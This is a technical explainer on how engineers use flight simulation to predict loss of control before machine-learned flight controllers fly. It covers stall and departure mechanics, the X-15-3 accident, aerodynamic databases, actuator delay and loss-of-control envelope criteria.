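# Predicting loss of controlled flight in simulation before learned controllers fly

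## Loss of controlled flight and learned controllers

Loss of control in flight occurs when an aircraft no longer responds to commands as intended and leaves the conditions it was designed for. It is the leading cause of fatal accidents in commercial aviation worldwide and in American general aviation (roughly, private and other non-airline flying), according to the *Airplane Flying Handbook*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots.

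A learned controller is a control law whose parameters come from machine learning. It can put an aircraft into the same dangerous states as a pilot can, but in ways no trained pilot would. Engineers therefore test it first in simulation, where a computer calculates how the aircraft would move and the controller responds as it would in the air. They look for commands and conditions that lead to a stall, a spin or an oscillation. Their findings are limited by the accuracy of the aerodynamic model, the tables or functions that give the forces and moments on the aircraft for each flight condition and control position. This model tends to be least accurate at extreme angles to the airflow, where aircraft also go out of control most easily.

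### How an aircraft leaves controlled flight

Angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and the aircraft's longitudinal axis, seen from the side. It can be large even when the nose is level with the horizon, because the air meets a fast-sinking aircraft from below. Lift grows with angle of attack up to a critical value. Past that value the wing stalls, meaning that the airflow breaks away from its upper surface and lift falls. This can happen at any airspeed and in any attitude. ICAO's *AUPRTA Rev 3.0* (2017), a training aid on upsets for airline pilots, lists the signs of a stall as buffeting, weak pitch and roll control, and a descent that the pilot cannot stop.

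Sideslip is the angle between the oncoming air and the aircraft's plane of symmetry. An aircraft in sideslip travels partly sideways. Normally the tail fin acts like a weathervane and turns the nose back into the oncoming air.

At high angle of attack, an aircraft can lose its weathervane stability, which may lead to a departure, an uncommanded and diverging motion. *Control-System Techniques for Improved Departure/Spin Resistance for Fighter Aircraft* (Nguyen, Gilbert and Ogburn, 1980) analyzes NASA data for a configuration typical of fighters of the time. At low speed, the aircraft had lost its weathervane stability by an angle of attack of about 16 degrees but reached maximum lift only at about 30, so a pilot who wanted the tightest turn had to fly well into the unstable range. Its tendency to roll away from a sideslip still kept it from diverging. At Mach 0.9 (nine tenths of the speed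 of sound) and near 20 degrees, that tendency was no longer enough, and the data indicated a possible "nose slice", in which the nose swings sideways and keeps going. The aircraft also had a range of roll reversal, where a command to roll right makes it roll left.

Fast rolling makes matters worse, in two ways. If an aircraft at 20 degrees angle of attack rolls 90 degrees about its own long axis, the whole 20 degrees turns into sideslip. Fighters therefore roll more nearly about their direction of flight, but this brings in the second effect. A fighter carries most of its mass along the fuselage, like a dumbbell, and a spinning dumbbell tries to set itself at right angles to the axis of rotation. The resulting nose-up moment is

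$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(I_z - I_x)\,p^2 \sin 2\alpha$$

where $I_z$ and $I_x$ are the moments of inertia about the aircraft's vertical and longitudinal axes, $p$ is the roll rate about the direction of flight and $\alpha$ is the angle of attack. Doubling the roll rate quadruples the moment. A controller that asks for a very quick roll at high angle of attack can thus raise the angle further without ever having asked for that.

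If an aircraft yaws (swings its nose left or right) while it stalls, it may enter a spin. In a spin, the aircraft descends in a corkscrew, with at least one wing stalled and the two wings producing different lift and drag.

Control-induced oscillation can occur without a stall. It arises when corrections come too late, so that each one adds to the swing it should have stopped, much as a driver can fishtail a car by steering against a skid half a second late. Both pilots and computers can cause it when their inputs fall out of phase with the aircraft's motion. When a pilot causes it, it is usually called pilot-induced oscillation.

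### The loop from sensor to control surface

Sensors measure the aircraft's speed, rotation rates and angles to the airflow. A flight control computer compares these measurements with the pilot's or autopilot's commands and calculates how far to move each control surface: the elevator on the tail for pitch (nose up or down), the ailerons on the wings for roll, and the rudder on the fin for yaw. Actuators move the surfaces, the aircraft responds, and the sensors measure the new motion. This cycle repeats many times a second.

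The gain is how much surface movement the computer commands for a given error. The aircraft responds sluggishly when the gain is low and crisply when it is high, but at high gain any delay in the loop can turn correction into oscillation. Surfaces also have limits of travel and speed, so once the rudder is at its stop, a larger command has no further effect.

Designers usually split flight control into two loops. The inner loop moves the control surfaces to achieve a target rotation rate or attitude. The slower outer loop sets the target rate, attitude or path. When a pilot flies a modern fighter by hand, the computer runs the inner loop and the pilot acts as the outer loop.

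### Where the learning sits

Machine learning can enter this structure at different points, and the ways it can go wrong differ accordingly.

A policy is a function, often a neural network, that turns measurements into commands. Engineers can train one in simulation and then freeze it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (Sayyed, Konar and Sinha, 2026) describes a policy trained to bring a simulated F-18 research aircraft out of a flat spin. In a flat spin, the aircraft turns like a disc with its nose near the horizon, and the elevator has little effect. The policy learned over 6,000 simulated episodes by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The reward first penalised rotation. Once the rotation rates dropped below about ten degrees per second, it also favoured holding a chosen angle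 of attack. The finished policy set the elevator, ailerons and rudder directly and stopped the spin in simulation.

All of that experience came from one set of aerodynamic equations. If the real rudder is weaker in a spin than the modelled one, the policy will still receive measurements showing that the aircraft is turning, and it may hold the rudder over for longer, which corrects part of the error. Feedback does not help if a control works in the opposite direction from the model's prediction, as in roll reversal. Each correction then takes the aircraft further from control, and the policy cannot adapt because it is frozen.

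A controller that keeps learning in flight could adjust, which is most attractive after damage, when no model made beforehand still fits the aircraft. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which NASA and Boeing flew on a modified F-15 between 2006 and 2008. The self-adjusting network improved pitch control with structural damage, but the results with control-surface faults ranged from slightly better pitch response to occasional pilot-induced roll oscillations.

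The risk comes largely from the speed of learning. A controller that learns fast behaves like one with a high gain, so it can drive actuators to their limits and excite motions that its designers left out of the model. A learning algorithm also needs movement to learn from. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) describes how the algorithm can fit sensor noise when the aircraft flies steadily with almost no error. The algorithm may also learn the wrong thing. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) reports inverted model parameters in two trials on a Cessna Citation jet.

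The most cautious arrangement keeps machine learning out of the inner loop. A learned agent replaces the pilot and sends commands, such as a roll rate or a load factor (how many g to pull), to a conventional flight control law, which moves the surfaces. Nguyen and colleagues describe how control laws on fighters such as the F-15, F-16 and F-18 greatly reduce departures and spins, using features such as angle-of-attack limiters and links between aileron and rudder that limit sideslip. If the agent's command is too large, the control law reduces it.

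This protection is partial. The limiter relies on an aerodynamic model and inherits its errors. An agent can also fall out of phase with the aircraft, as pilots do in pilot-induced oscillation even with a conventional law beneath them. In addition, the conventional law was cleared through certification testing, which according to ICAO assumes that control inputs come from training and experience and are not arbitrary deflections. A learned agent has no such habits unless its training happened to produce them, so it may try command sequences that no test pilot thought worth flying. This is one argument for a further guard outside both the agent and the law. The X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI has flown, has such a guard. The Air Current reports that the guard monitors more than 200 limits and hands control to a safety pilot when the aircraft nears one.

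### Why a learned policy is harder to clear

Clearing a control law means establishing that it is safe to fly over a stated flight envelope, the range of speed, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip and load that the clearance covers. The method for conventional laws is old and works well. The designer picks a grid of flight conditions, chooses a few gains for each and programs the computer to switch between them as conditions change. The controller at each grid point is a classical one, so engineers can calculate its gain and phase margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the extra phase lag the loop could tolerate. A reviewer can read the gains, check the margins and ask for a flight test wherever the margins look small.

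Very little of this carries over to learned controllers. The spin-recovery policy of Sayyed and colleagues contains about 36,000 adjustable numbers, judging by the layer sizes they give, and none has a physical meaning like "rudder per degree of sideslip". Engineers can still approximate a frozen policy by a linear law around one flight condition and calculate margins there, but those margins hold only near that condition. Ordinary training does not force the network to respond similarly when the angle of attack changes by two degrees, and testing only separate points would miss a steep change between them. Conventional laws also have gaps between their grid points, but the designer chooses how the law behaves in those gaps.

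The difficulty is greater for a controller that learns in flight, because its parameters change after engineers have tested it. Jacklin found in 2008 that the classical margins had no settled equivalent for adaptive controllers, and that the FAA had certified no adaptive controller for civil airspace. For some adaptive laws, designers can prove that errors stay bounded, given assumptions about the aircraft. Emami and colleagues write that a solid basis for stability has often not been established for controllers built from a single network without any model of the aircraft. With so few analytical guarantees, the case for safety has to rely much more on simulation.

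### The loss of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The accident showed the risk of a controller that changes itself in flight. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

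That system, the Honeywell MH-96, adjusted its own gains in flight, though it was not machine learning in today's sense. It monitored its output for the slow oscillation that would indicate instability, raising the gain while there was none and cutting it when oscillation appeared. This kept the gain as high as stability allowed, from thick air to near-vacuum. Pilots rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two sister aircraft, which had ordinary stability augmentation.

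Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, electrical arcing from an experiment in the wing-tip pod began disturbing the aircraft's systems, and the disturbance lasted almost three minutes. Warning lights came on. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the nose began to drift slowly to the right. Near the top of the climb, Adams took direct control of the small thrusters that steer the aircraft where the air is too thin for control surfaces. He apparently misread a display that had two modes, and the drift went uncorrected. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. After three turns the aircraft left the spin and entered an inverted dive. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Seventeen seconds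 later the aircraft began to break up.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that structural loads from that oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They trace the start of the accident to the arcing and also fault ground controllers who kept telling Adams he looked good. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he took direct control, and doing so would probably have prevented the limit cycle.

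Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, put more of the blame on the controller. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and removed 80 percent of the effectiveness of one control surface partway through the climb. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, fell into a spinning dive and showed the limit cycle. They concluded that the MH-96 could not adapt to so large a change, and that with a modern adaptive law every X-15 flight would have returned safely. But NASA's account of the cause is stronger. The 80 percent loss was an assumption, sufficient to produce something like the crash, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one did. They also had no flight recordings from the accident, while the NASA analysts worked with telemetry.

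### What a prediction claims

Reproducing a crash forty years later is easier than predicting, before a new controller flies, which conditions and commands will lead to loss of control. A useful prediction must be specific enough to be proven wrong, for example that a given roll command at a given speed and angle of attack will make the aircraft depart from controlled flight.

A prediction from simulation can be wrong in two ways. A missed danger is a condition that the simulation shows as safe but in which the real aircraft loses control. A false alarm is a predicted loss of control that would not happen in flight. Both errors could easily arise with the fighter that Nguyen and colleagues studied, because the angle of attack at which its roll response reversed depended on speed. The reversal began above 16 degrees at Mach 0.9, and at a higher angle at low speed. An engineer with only the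 low-speed data would have cleared fast flight at 18 degrees, where a command to roll right would have rolled the aircraft left. Applying the Mach 0.9 data at every speed would have ruled out 18 degrees at low speed, where the controls still worked in the right direction.

The aircraft can be lost if the simulation misses a danger. A false alarm leads to reduced performance or months of redesign to fix a problem that does not exist. It also tends to go uncorrected, because few people will fly a condition that the simulation has predicted to be fatal.

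## How the simulated aircraft is built

A flight simulation predicts a manoeuvre by repeating one short calculation, typically 25 to 100 times for each second of flight. Each repetition starts from the aircraft's current motion, works out the forces on it, and uses them to predict its motion a small step later. Some simulations leave out effects that cause certain kinds of loss of control, so those kinds never appear in the results, no matter how many flights engineers run.

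### One time step

The simulated aircraft has six degrees of freedom, because it can move along three axes and rotate about three. Its state is the list of numbers that describes it at one instant. For an F-16, Garza and Morelli (2003), in *A Collection of Nonlinear Aircraft Simulations in MATLAB*, use 13: airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip, three attitude angles, three rotation rates, three position coordinates and engine power. One time step then runs as follows:

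1. The controller reads the latest sensor values and issues a command for each control surface and the throttle.
2. Actuator models move the surfaces towards the commanded positions, as fast as their limits allow.
3. The aerodynamic model takes the airflow angles, rotation rates and surface positions and returns six coefficients, three for force and three for moment.
4. The program scales the coefficients up to forces and moments and adds thrust and gravity.
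5. The equations of motion convert these into accelerations, and an integration routine advances the state by one step.
6. Sensor models add noise, filtering and delay to the new state and pass the result to the controller.

The equations of motion are Newton's second law and its counterpart for rotation. Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, write them compactly for a small flying-wing drone:

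$$m(\dot{\mathbf v} + \boldsymbol\omega \times \mathbf v) = \mathbf F_{\text{aero}} + \mathbf F_{\text{prop}} + m\mathbf g$$

$$\mathbf I\dot{\boldsymbol\omega} + \boldsymbol\omega \times \mathbf I\boldsymbol\omega = \mathbf M_{\text{aero}} + \mathbf M_{\text{prop}}$$

Here $m$ is the mass, and $\mathbf v = (u, v, w)$ is the velocity along the aircraft's forward, rightward and downward axes. $\boldsymbol\omega = (p, q, r)$ is the vector of roll, pitch and yaw rates, $\mathbf g$ is gravity expressed in the same axes, and $\mathbf I$ is the matrix of moments of inertia. $\mathbf F$ and $\mathbf M$ are the forces and moments from the air and from the engine or propeller. A dot means a rate of change, and the cross products appear because the axes turn with the aircraft.

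The aerodynamic part comes from the six coefficients:

$$\mathbf F_{\text{aero}} = \bar q S\,(C_X, C_Y, C_Z), \qquad \mathbf M_{\text{aero}} = \bar q S\,(b\,C_l,\ \bar c\,C_m,\ b\,C_n)$$

$S$ is the wing area, $b$ the wingspan and $\bar c$ the mean chord, the average distance from the front of the wing to the back. $C_X$, $C_Y$ and $C_Z$ are the force coefficients along the three axes, and $C_l$, $C_m$ and $C_n$ are the coefficients for roll, pitch and yaw. The dynamic pressure is $\bar q = \tfrac12\rho V^2$, where $\rho$ is the air density and $V$ the airspeed; it is unrelated to the pitch rate $q$. In still air, the angle of attack is $\alpha = \arctan(w/u)$ and the sideslip is $\beta = \arcsin(v/V)$.

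The term $\boldsymbol\omega \times \mathbf I\boldsymbol\omega$ contains the dumbbell effect that raises the nose in a fast roll, which appears as a pitching moment $(I_z - I_x)\,p\,r$. An aircraft that rolls at a rate $\Omega$ about its direction of flight has $p = \Omega\cos\alpha$ and $r = \Omega\sin\alpha$ about its own axes, and their product gives the $\sin 2\alpha$ formula stated earlier. The only aircraft data this moment requires are the mass properties, which engineers know well, so a simulation can compute it correctly even with mediocre aerodynamic data. In NASA's 1979 *Simulator study of stall/post-stall characteristics of a fighter airplane*, which used wind-tunnel data for the F-16, the simulated aircraft resisted the classical yaw departure but could depart in pitch through this coupling. Whether it departs also depends on how much nose-down moment the elevator can supply,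 which has to come from wind-tunnel tests.

The integration routine turns accelerations into motion. Euler's method, the simplest, multiplies each rate of change by the length of the time step and adds the result to the old value. Runge–Kutta methods lose less accuracy because they evaluate the rates at several points within the step. Garza and Morelli cap the step at 0.035 seconds in their piloted simulations to limit the loss of accuracy. The equations for the usual roll, pitch and yaw angles break down when the nose points straight up or down. Garza and Morelli avoid this by making the pitch angle skip from 89.99 to 90.01 degrees, while Bøhn and colleagues use quaternions, which describe attitude with four numbers and don't break down at any angle.

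Both models treat the aircraft as rigid. In such a simulation, a controller that sets the wings bending will look harmless.

### Assembling a moment coefficient

Each coefficient is a sum of separate effects. For rolling moment, the F-16 model of Garza and Morelli uses

$$C_l = C_{l,0}(\alpha,\beta) + \Delta C_{l,a}(\alpha,\beta)\,\frac{\delta_a}{20^\circ} + \Delta C_{l,r}(\alpha,\beta)\,\frac{\delta_r}{30^\circ} + \frac{b}{2V}\left[C_{l_p}(\alpha)\,p + C_{l_r}(\alpha)\,r\right]$$

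The first term gives the static rolling moment, which acts on an aircraft held still in the airflow with its controls centred. The next two give the effect of 20 degrees of aileron and 30 degrees of rudder, scaled to the actual deflections $\delta_a$ and $\delta_r$. The bracket gives the effect of rotation, which is mostly damping because a rolling wing meets the air at a different angle on each side. The program looks up every function of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in a table and interpolates linearly between the entries.

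The scaling assumes that ten degrees of aileron has half the effect of twenty. *Development of Non-Linear, Low-Speed Aerodynamic Model for the F-16/VISTA* (Kay, Ralston and Lash, 1997) dropped that assumption for the aircraft that later became the X-62A. In its tables, a control surface's effect depends on the size of its deflection and on whether the aircraft is slipping towards or away from that surface.

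Pitching moment has fewer terms, which makes it easier to work by hand. Grauer and Morelli, in *A Generic Nonlinear Aerodynamic Model for Aircraft*, replaced the tables of eight aircraft with short polynomials. Their linear terms for the F-16C are

$$C_m = -0.024 - 0.288\,\alpha - 8.267\,\frac{\bar c\,q}{2V} - 0.563\,\delta_e$$

with angles in radians and the elevator deflection $\delta_e$ positive when the trailing edge goes down. The flight condition in this example is illustrative. The aircraft flies at 150 metres per second at sea level and 10 degrees angle of attack, pitching up at 20 degrees per second, with the elevator 5 degrees trailing edge up.

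| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −0.024 |
| Angle of attack | −0.288 × 0.175 | −0.050 |
| Pitch rate | −8.267 × 0.0040 | −0.033 |
| Elevator | −0.563 × (−0.087) | +0.049 |
| Total $C_m$ | | −0.058 |

The dynamic pressure is about 13,800 pascals, the wing area 27.9 square metres and the mean chord 3.45 metres. The moment is therefore about −77,000 newton-metres, nose down. Dividing the moment by a pitch inertia of 75,700 kilogram-square metres gives an angular acceleration of about −58 degrees per second squared. After one step of 0.01 seconds, the pitch rate falls from 20 to about 19.4 degrees per second. The nonlinear terms in the same fit would change the total by less than two percent here, though they matter more near the stall.

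The minus sign in front of $0.288\,\alpha$ makes this aircraft stable in pitch, since a rise in angle of attack pushes the nose back down. The real F-16 is designed to be unstable or nearly so, and a policy trained on the stable version would have learned to fly a different kind of aircraft. Grauer and Morelli moved the centre of gravity in some of their models so that a pilot could fly them without a flight control computer. A small shift is enough to change the sign. With the fit's lift slope of 4.458 per radian, moving the centre of gravity back by a tenth of the mean chord adds roughly 0.45 to the coefficient, which changes it from −0.288 to about +0.16.

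The form of the functions also limits which departures a model can show. Grauer and Morelli fitted the roll and yaw coefficients with the angle of attack $\alpha$ set to zero, and their formulas for those two axes do not contain $\alpha$. The roll and yaw coefficients in the drone model of Bøhn and colleagues do not depend on $\alpha$ either. In both models, weathervane stability is therefore the same at an angle of attack of 25 degrees as in level cruise. Both models can stall, but neither can show the loss of weathervane stability that leads to a nose slice. An engineer who searched either model for yaw departures at high angle of attack could conclude, without good evidence, that the aircraft is not prone to them.

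### Where the numbers come from

Most static terms come from wind tunnels. Technicians mount a scale model on a balance that measures forces and moments, then step it through a range of angles. Shah, Murphy and their co-workers tested a 3.5 percent scale model of a NASA airliner design this way, from −5 to 85 degrees angle of attack and out to 45 degrees of sideslip either way. Few real flights will leave that range. But the test ran at Mach 0.06 and a Reynolds number of 0.24 million. The Reynolds number measures the air's momentum relative to its viscosity and grows with size and speed; for a full-size airliner it is in the tens of millions. It affects where the airflow separates from the wing, so static tests on small models are least dependable around the stall. Low-speed tests also leave out the effects of flight near the speed of sound.

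Engineers measure damping with a forced-oscillation rig, because a static test can't measure it. The rig rocks the model back and forth about one axis while the balance records the moment. The part of the moment in step with the rotation rate gives the damping term. This term holds for the amplitude and frequency of the test, and separated flow may respond differently to a larger or faster motion. The data also tend to cover few flight conditions. The textbook F-16 model has rotation-rate data only at zero sideslip, but an aircraft departing from controlled flight rarely has zero sideslip.

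A rotary balance spins the model steadily about the direction of the wind, which reproduces a developed spin quite well but not the entry, when the rates are still changing. Kay and colleagues note that earlier F-16 data sets relied on linear damping terms alone. They combined damping terms with rotary data in one model, which takes some care because both describe the effects of rotation, and simply adding them would count part of those effects twice.

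Computational fluid dynamics calculates the airflow from its governing equations. No tunnel walls or supports disturb the flow, and the calculation can be run at full scale. It is again weakest in separated flow, which contains eddies too small and numerous to calculate directly in a reasonable time, so the programs approximate them. In practice, engineers combine methods. In *Preliminary Test Results for Stability and Control Characteristics*, Cunningham, Shah and colleagues used two wind tunnels, a water tunnel with dye to make the flow visible, and computed flows to prepare one simulator database for an airliner with its tailplane on top of the fin.

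Flight data come from the aircraft itself, at its true size and speed. They cover only what someone has already flown, which seldom includes much flight beyond the stall, and a new design has no flight data before its first flight. Unusually, Kay and colleagues could correct their wind-tunnel data with recordings from a programme that had deliberately flown the aircraft at high angle of attack.

Their model also illustrates that a wide database may have to be assembled from several sources. According to Virginia Tech, designing and evaluating flight controls requires data from at least −90 to +90 degrees angle of attack. Kay and colleagues covered −80 to +90 degrees by combining data from three wind tunnels. They used the first for −5 to 60 degrees, the second for angles above 60 and larger sideslip angles, and the third for inverted flight.

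Most databases stop well short of that, but the simulation usually keeps running beyond their limits. Garza and Morelli's programs, for example, extrapolate in a straight line from the nearest data points when the state goes outside the tables. A simulated F-16 that departs at 40 degrees can therefore tumble through 70 degrees in a smooth and plausible way, even though the motion is calculated from values that nobody measured.

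### Actuators, delay, sensors and wind

A controller that works on a perfect simulated aircraft may still lose control of a real one, because control surface movements and measurements are delayed on a real aircraft.

*Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* (2024), a learning study on the F-16, models each actuator as a first-order lag with a time constant of 0.0495 seconds, so a surface moves about 63 percent of the way to a suddenly commanded position in that time. Bøhn and colleagues give their drone's actuators a second-order response, stops at 30 degrees in either direction and a top speed of 200 degrees per second. Garza and Morelli's F-16 model has stops but connects the pilot's inputs directly to the surfaces, so anyone who tests a fast policy on it has to add actuator models first.

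A rate limit causes a lag that grows with the size of the command. A surface limited to 200 degrees per second can follow a smooth swing of 30 degrees either way only up to about one cycle per second. If the policy commands the same swing twice a second, the surface is still moving one way after the command has reversed. So the aircraft may fly well with small corrections but begin to oscillate after one large upset.

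A pure delay of $\tau$ seconds simply adds a phase lag of $\omega\tau$ radians to a motion of frequency $\omega$. Engineers measure the phase margin at the crossover frequency, the highest frequency at which the loop still corrects strongly. An illustrative loop might have a crossover at 5 radians per second and a margin of 60 degrees before either lag is counted. The F-16 actuator reduces that margin by $\arctan(5 \times 0.0495)$, or 14 degrees, and a delay of 0.1 seconds reduces it by another 29. About 17 degrees remain, so the loop is stable, but with little margin. If a more aggressive controller moves the crossover to 10 radians per second, again with 60 degrees to start from, the actuator adds 26 degrees of lag and the same delay adds 57. The total is more than 80 degrees, so the oscillation grows. The longest delay the loop can tolerate falls from 0.16 seconds at the lower crossover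 to less than 0.06 at the higher one.

Reinforcement learning tends to produce aggressive control, since rewards usually favour quick corrections and a simulator without delay doesn't penalise them. Bøhn and colleagues included a penalty for changing the commands, partly to discourage oscillation. But oscillation doesn't always come from leaving delay out of the simulator. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a policy that swung the rudder continuously, visibly yawing the aircraft back and forth, in simulation and later in real flight. Replacing its rudder control with a conventional sideslip damper hardly reduced the rate of successful interceptions. The researchers suspected that the oscillation earned some reward but did not confirm it.

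Simulators model delay in varying detail. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) both delay the controller's commands by up to one step of 0.04 seconds, which would add up to 23 degrees of phase lag at 10 radians per second. Two rotorcraft papers model delay in more detail. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) models actuator, sensor and state estimator delays separately, with values estimated from the real machine. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) models the delay as a whole number of time steps, followed by an averaging window that simulates the gradual response of the actuators.

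Sensor noise matters because a high-gain controller passes it on to the control surfaces. The hypernetwork study adds random errors to every measurement, with standard deviations of 2 metres per second for airspeed and 0.01 radians per second (about 0.6 degrees per second) for the rotation rates. A policy that moved the elevator five degrees for each degree per second of pitch rate would turn that noise into about three degrees of constant elevator jitter. A filter can smooth the signal, but it adds phase lag. A first-order filter with a time constant of 0.05 seconds adds as much lag as the F-16 actuator does. Bøhn and colleagues added no sensor noise, so their results don't test this tradeoff between jitter and lag.

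Wind affects the simulated aircraft by changing its velocity relative to the air, from which the simulation calculates angle of attack and sideslip. An upward gust of 5 metres per second adds about 2 degrees of angle of attack to a jet flying at 150 metres per second, but about 16 degrees to Bøhn's drone at its normal 18 metres per second, enough to stall many wings. Most studies simulate turbulence with the Dryden model, which filters random noise to give gusts a realistic mix of slow and fast variation. The model describes continuous turbulence, so sudden wind shear and the wake of another aircraft require separate models.

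### The public models

Manufacturers keep their best simulations private, so research on learned control relies on a handful of published ones.

| Model | Angle of attack with data | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook F-16 (Garza and Morelli) | −10° to 45° | Low-speed data; rotation-rate data at zero sideslip only |
| F-16/VISTA (Kay and colleagues) | −80° to 90° | Low-speed data |
| Polynomial fits to eight aircraft (Grauer and Morelli) | −4° to 30° | Roll and yaw independent of angle of attack |
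| Skywalker X8 drone (Bøhn and colleagues) | Small angles | Flat-plate theory beyond, never checked by experiment |
| NASA Generic Transport Model | −5° to 85° in the static tests of Shah and Murphy | Small-scale, low-speed data |
| JSBSim | Set by each aircraft's file | Varies |

The textbook F-16 model is the most widely shared. Its data come from low-speed tests of a 16 percent scale model with the landing gear up, no external stores and no ground nearby. Heidlauf and colleagues, in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers*, released a version in MATLAB and Python as a benchmark for checking automated manoeuvres. *Learning to Reach, Swim, Walk and Fly in One Trial* (2021) uses their simulator to test how quickly an algorithm can learn to pull out of a dive. Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement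 Learning*, packaged the same dynamics in fewer than 300 lines of code, with the agent controlling the stick, rudder and throttle. The textbook model's aerodynamic coefficients do not depend on Mach number, so it cannot produce the nose slice that the data of Nguyen and colleagues indicate at Mach 0.9.

NASA's Generic Transport Model represents a twin-engine airliner. The open-source simulation *GTM_DesignSim* reproduces a flying 5.5 percent scale model of that airliner, which weighs about 22 kilograms and has a wingspan of two metres. NASA built the simulation to develop controllers that handle faults before trying them on the small aircraft. *Development of the Transport Class Model (TCM) Aircraft Simulation* describes a full-size version scaled up from the small one. It has rate-limited actuators and aerodynamic data that extend well outside the normal operating range. The full-size version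 is more relevant to loss of control in airliners, but scaling rules cannot restore aerodynamic effects that were missing from the small models' data because of their low Reynolds number.

JSBSim is an open-source program that solves the equations of motion for whichever aircraft the user loads. It supplies the integration routines, the atmosphere and Dryden turbulence, while the aircraft's file supplies the aerodynamics. Knowing that a controller was tested in JSBSim therefore tells a reader little about how the aircraft would behave at 50 degrees angle of attack. *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a confidential drone model, so outsiders cannot look up how that drone would behave there.

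Many JSBSim studies also place a conventional controller between the learned agent and the control surfaces. The F-16 in *BVR Gym* (2024), an environment for long-range air combat, has built-in controllers that keep the unstable aircraft stable, and the agent sends its commands to another controller layered on top of them. *BVR Sim* (2026) also makes the flight controller part of the simulator. This setup is sensible for training tactics. But if such an agent never loses control in a million simulated engagements, the conventional controller may be much of the reason, and the result is little evidence of how well an agent that moves the surfaces itself would keep control.

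## Measures that tell a simulation when control has been lost

A simulation produces only time histories of angles, rates, forces and commands, so engineers have to decide before the runs start which values count as loss of control. A claim that an agent never lost control in a million simulated engagements depends on that definition.

### Limits on the aircraft's motion

The simplest method is to set limits on angle of attack, sideslip, load factor, pitch and bank angle, and rotation rates, and to record a loss of control whenever the aircraft crosses one. This works with any controller, but an aircraft that crosses a single limit is often still under control. An airliner can exceed its usual bank angle in a hard turn away from other traffic while still responding normally to every command, and a fighter exceeds that angle on most flights.

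*Defining Commercial Transport Loss-of-Control* (Wilborn and Foster, 2004) proposed a more selective test for airliners. Its quantitative loss-of-control criteria plot ten variables in pairs to form five envelopes. *Loss of Control in Flight* (Macedo, Bidinotto and Bromfield) describes them as follows.

| Envelope | Variables on its axes | Typical events outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse aerodynamics | Angle of attack, relative to the stall-warning angle; sideslip, relative to that of an approach in the strongest demonstrated crosswind | Stall, excessive sideslip |
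| Unusual attitude | Bank angle (limits ±45°); pitch angle (limits −10° and +25°) | Steep bank, nose very high or low |
| Structural integrity | Load factor; normalised airspeed | Overload, overspeed |
| Dynamic pitch control | Pitch angle plus one second of pitch rate; percentage of pitch control in use | Pitching against the command |
| Dynamic roll control | Bank angle plus one second of roll rate; percentage of roll control in use | Rolling against the command |

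Normalised airspeed is 0 at the stall-warning speed and 1 at the maximum operating speed. In Macedo and colleagues' simulated Boeing 777, these speeds were 200 and 330 knots with the flaps up, so 265 knots is 0.5. The two dynamic envelopes use the aircraft's attitude projected one second ahead at its current rate of rotation. An aircraft banked 20 degrees and rolling further at 40 degrees per second has a dynamic roll attitude of 60 degrees, and the envelope compares that angle with the pilot's stick input.

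The test then counts how many envelopes the aircraft has left. Normal manoeuvres, even aggressive ones, rarely leave more than one. Leaving two is borderline, and leaving three or more counts as loss of control. Wilborn and Foster based the rule on 24 sets of accident and incident data. *Aircraft Accident Prevention*, by Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues, reports that stalls triggered 45.8 percent of those events, rolls caused by sideslip 25 percent and pilot-induced oscillation 12.5 percent.

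Pilots' ratings do not always agree with the number of envelopes the aircraft leaves. Macedo and colleagues had six experienced pilots fly 108 runs in the simulated 777 with an engine failure, a weakened elevator, delayed controls or ice. After each run, the pilot rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 10 means that control was lost. The worst scenario combined delayed controls with icing, which made the aircraft stall sooner and its control surfaces less effective. Pilots consistently gave the instrument approach in this scenario a 10, but the aircraft typically left only two envelopes in those runs. Across all runs, the ratings and the envelope counts had a rank correlation of 0.47, and most of that correlation came from runs in which little was wrong.

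Part of the mismatch came from the tasks. The pilots had to hold pitch, bank and speed within stated tolerances, so anyone who succeeded also stayed inside the attitude and speed limits. A policy whose reward penalises pitch and bank errors would probably stay inside them too, even if it had to move the controls violently to do so. The limits also described a healthy aircraft, and no envelope measured how hard the pilot was working. Macedo and colleagues suggest investigating the rate of control movement as an additional measure. Engineers can easily record that rate for a learned controller and use it to identify a policy that keeps control only through constant large corrections.

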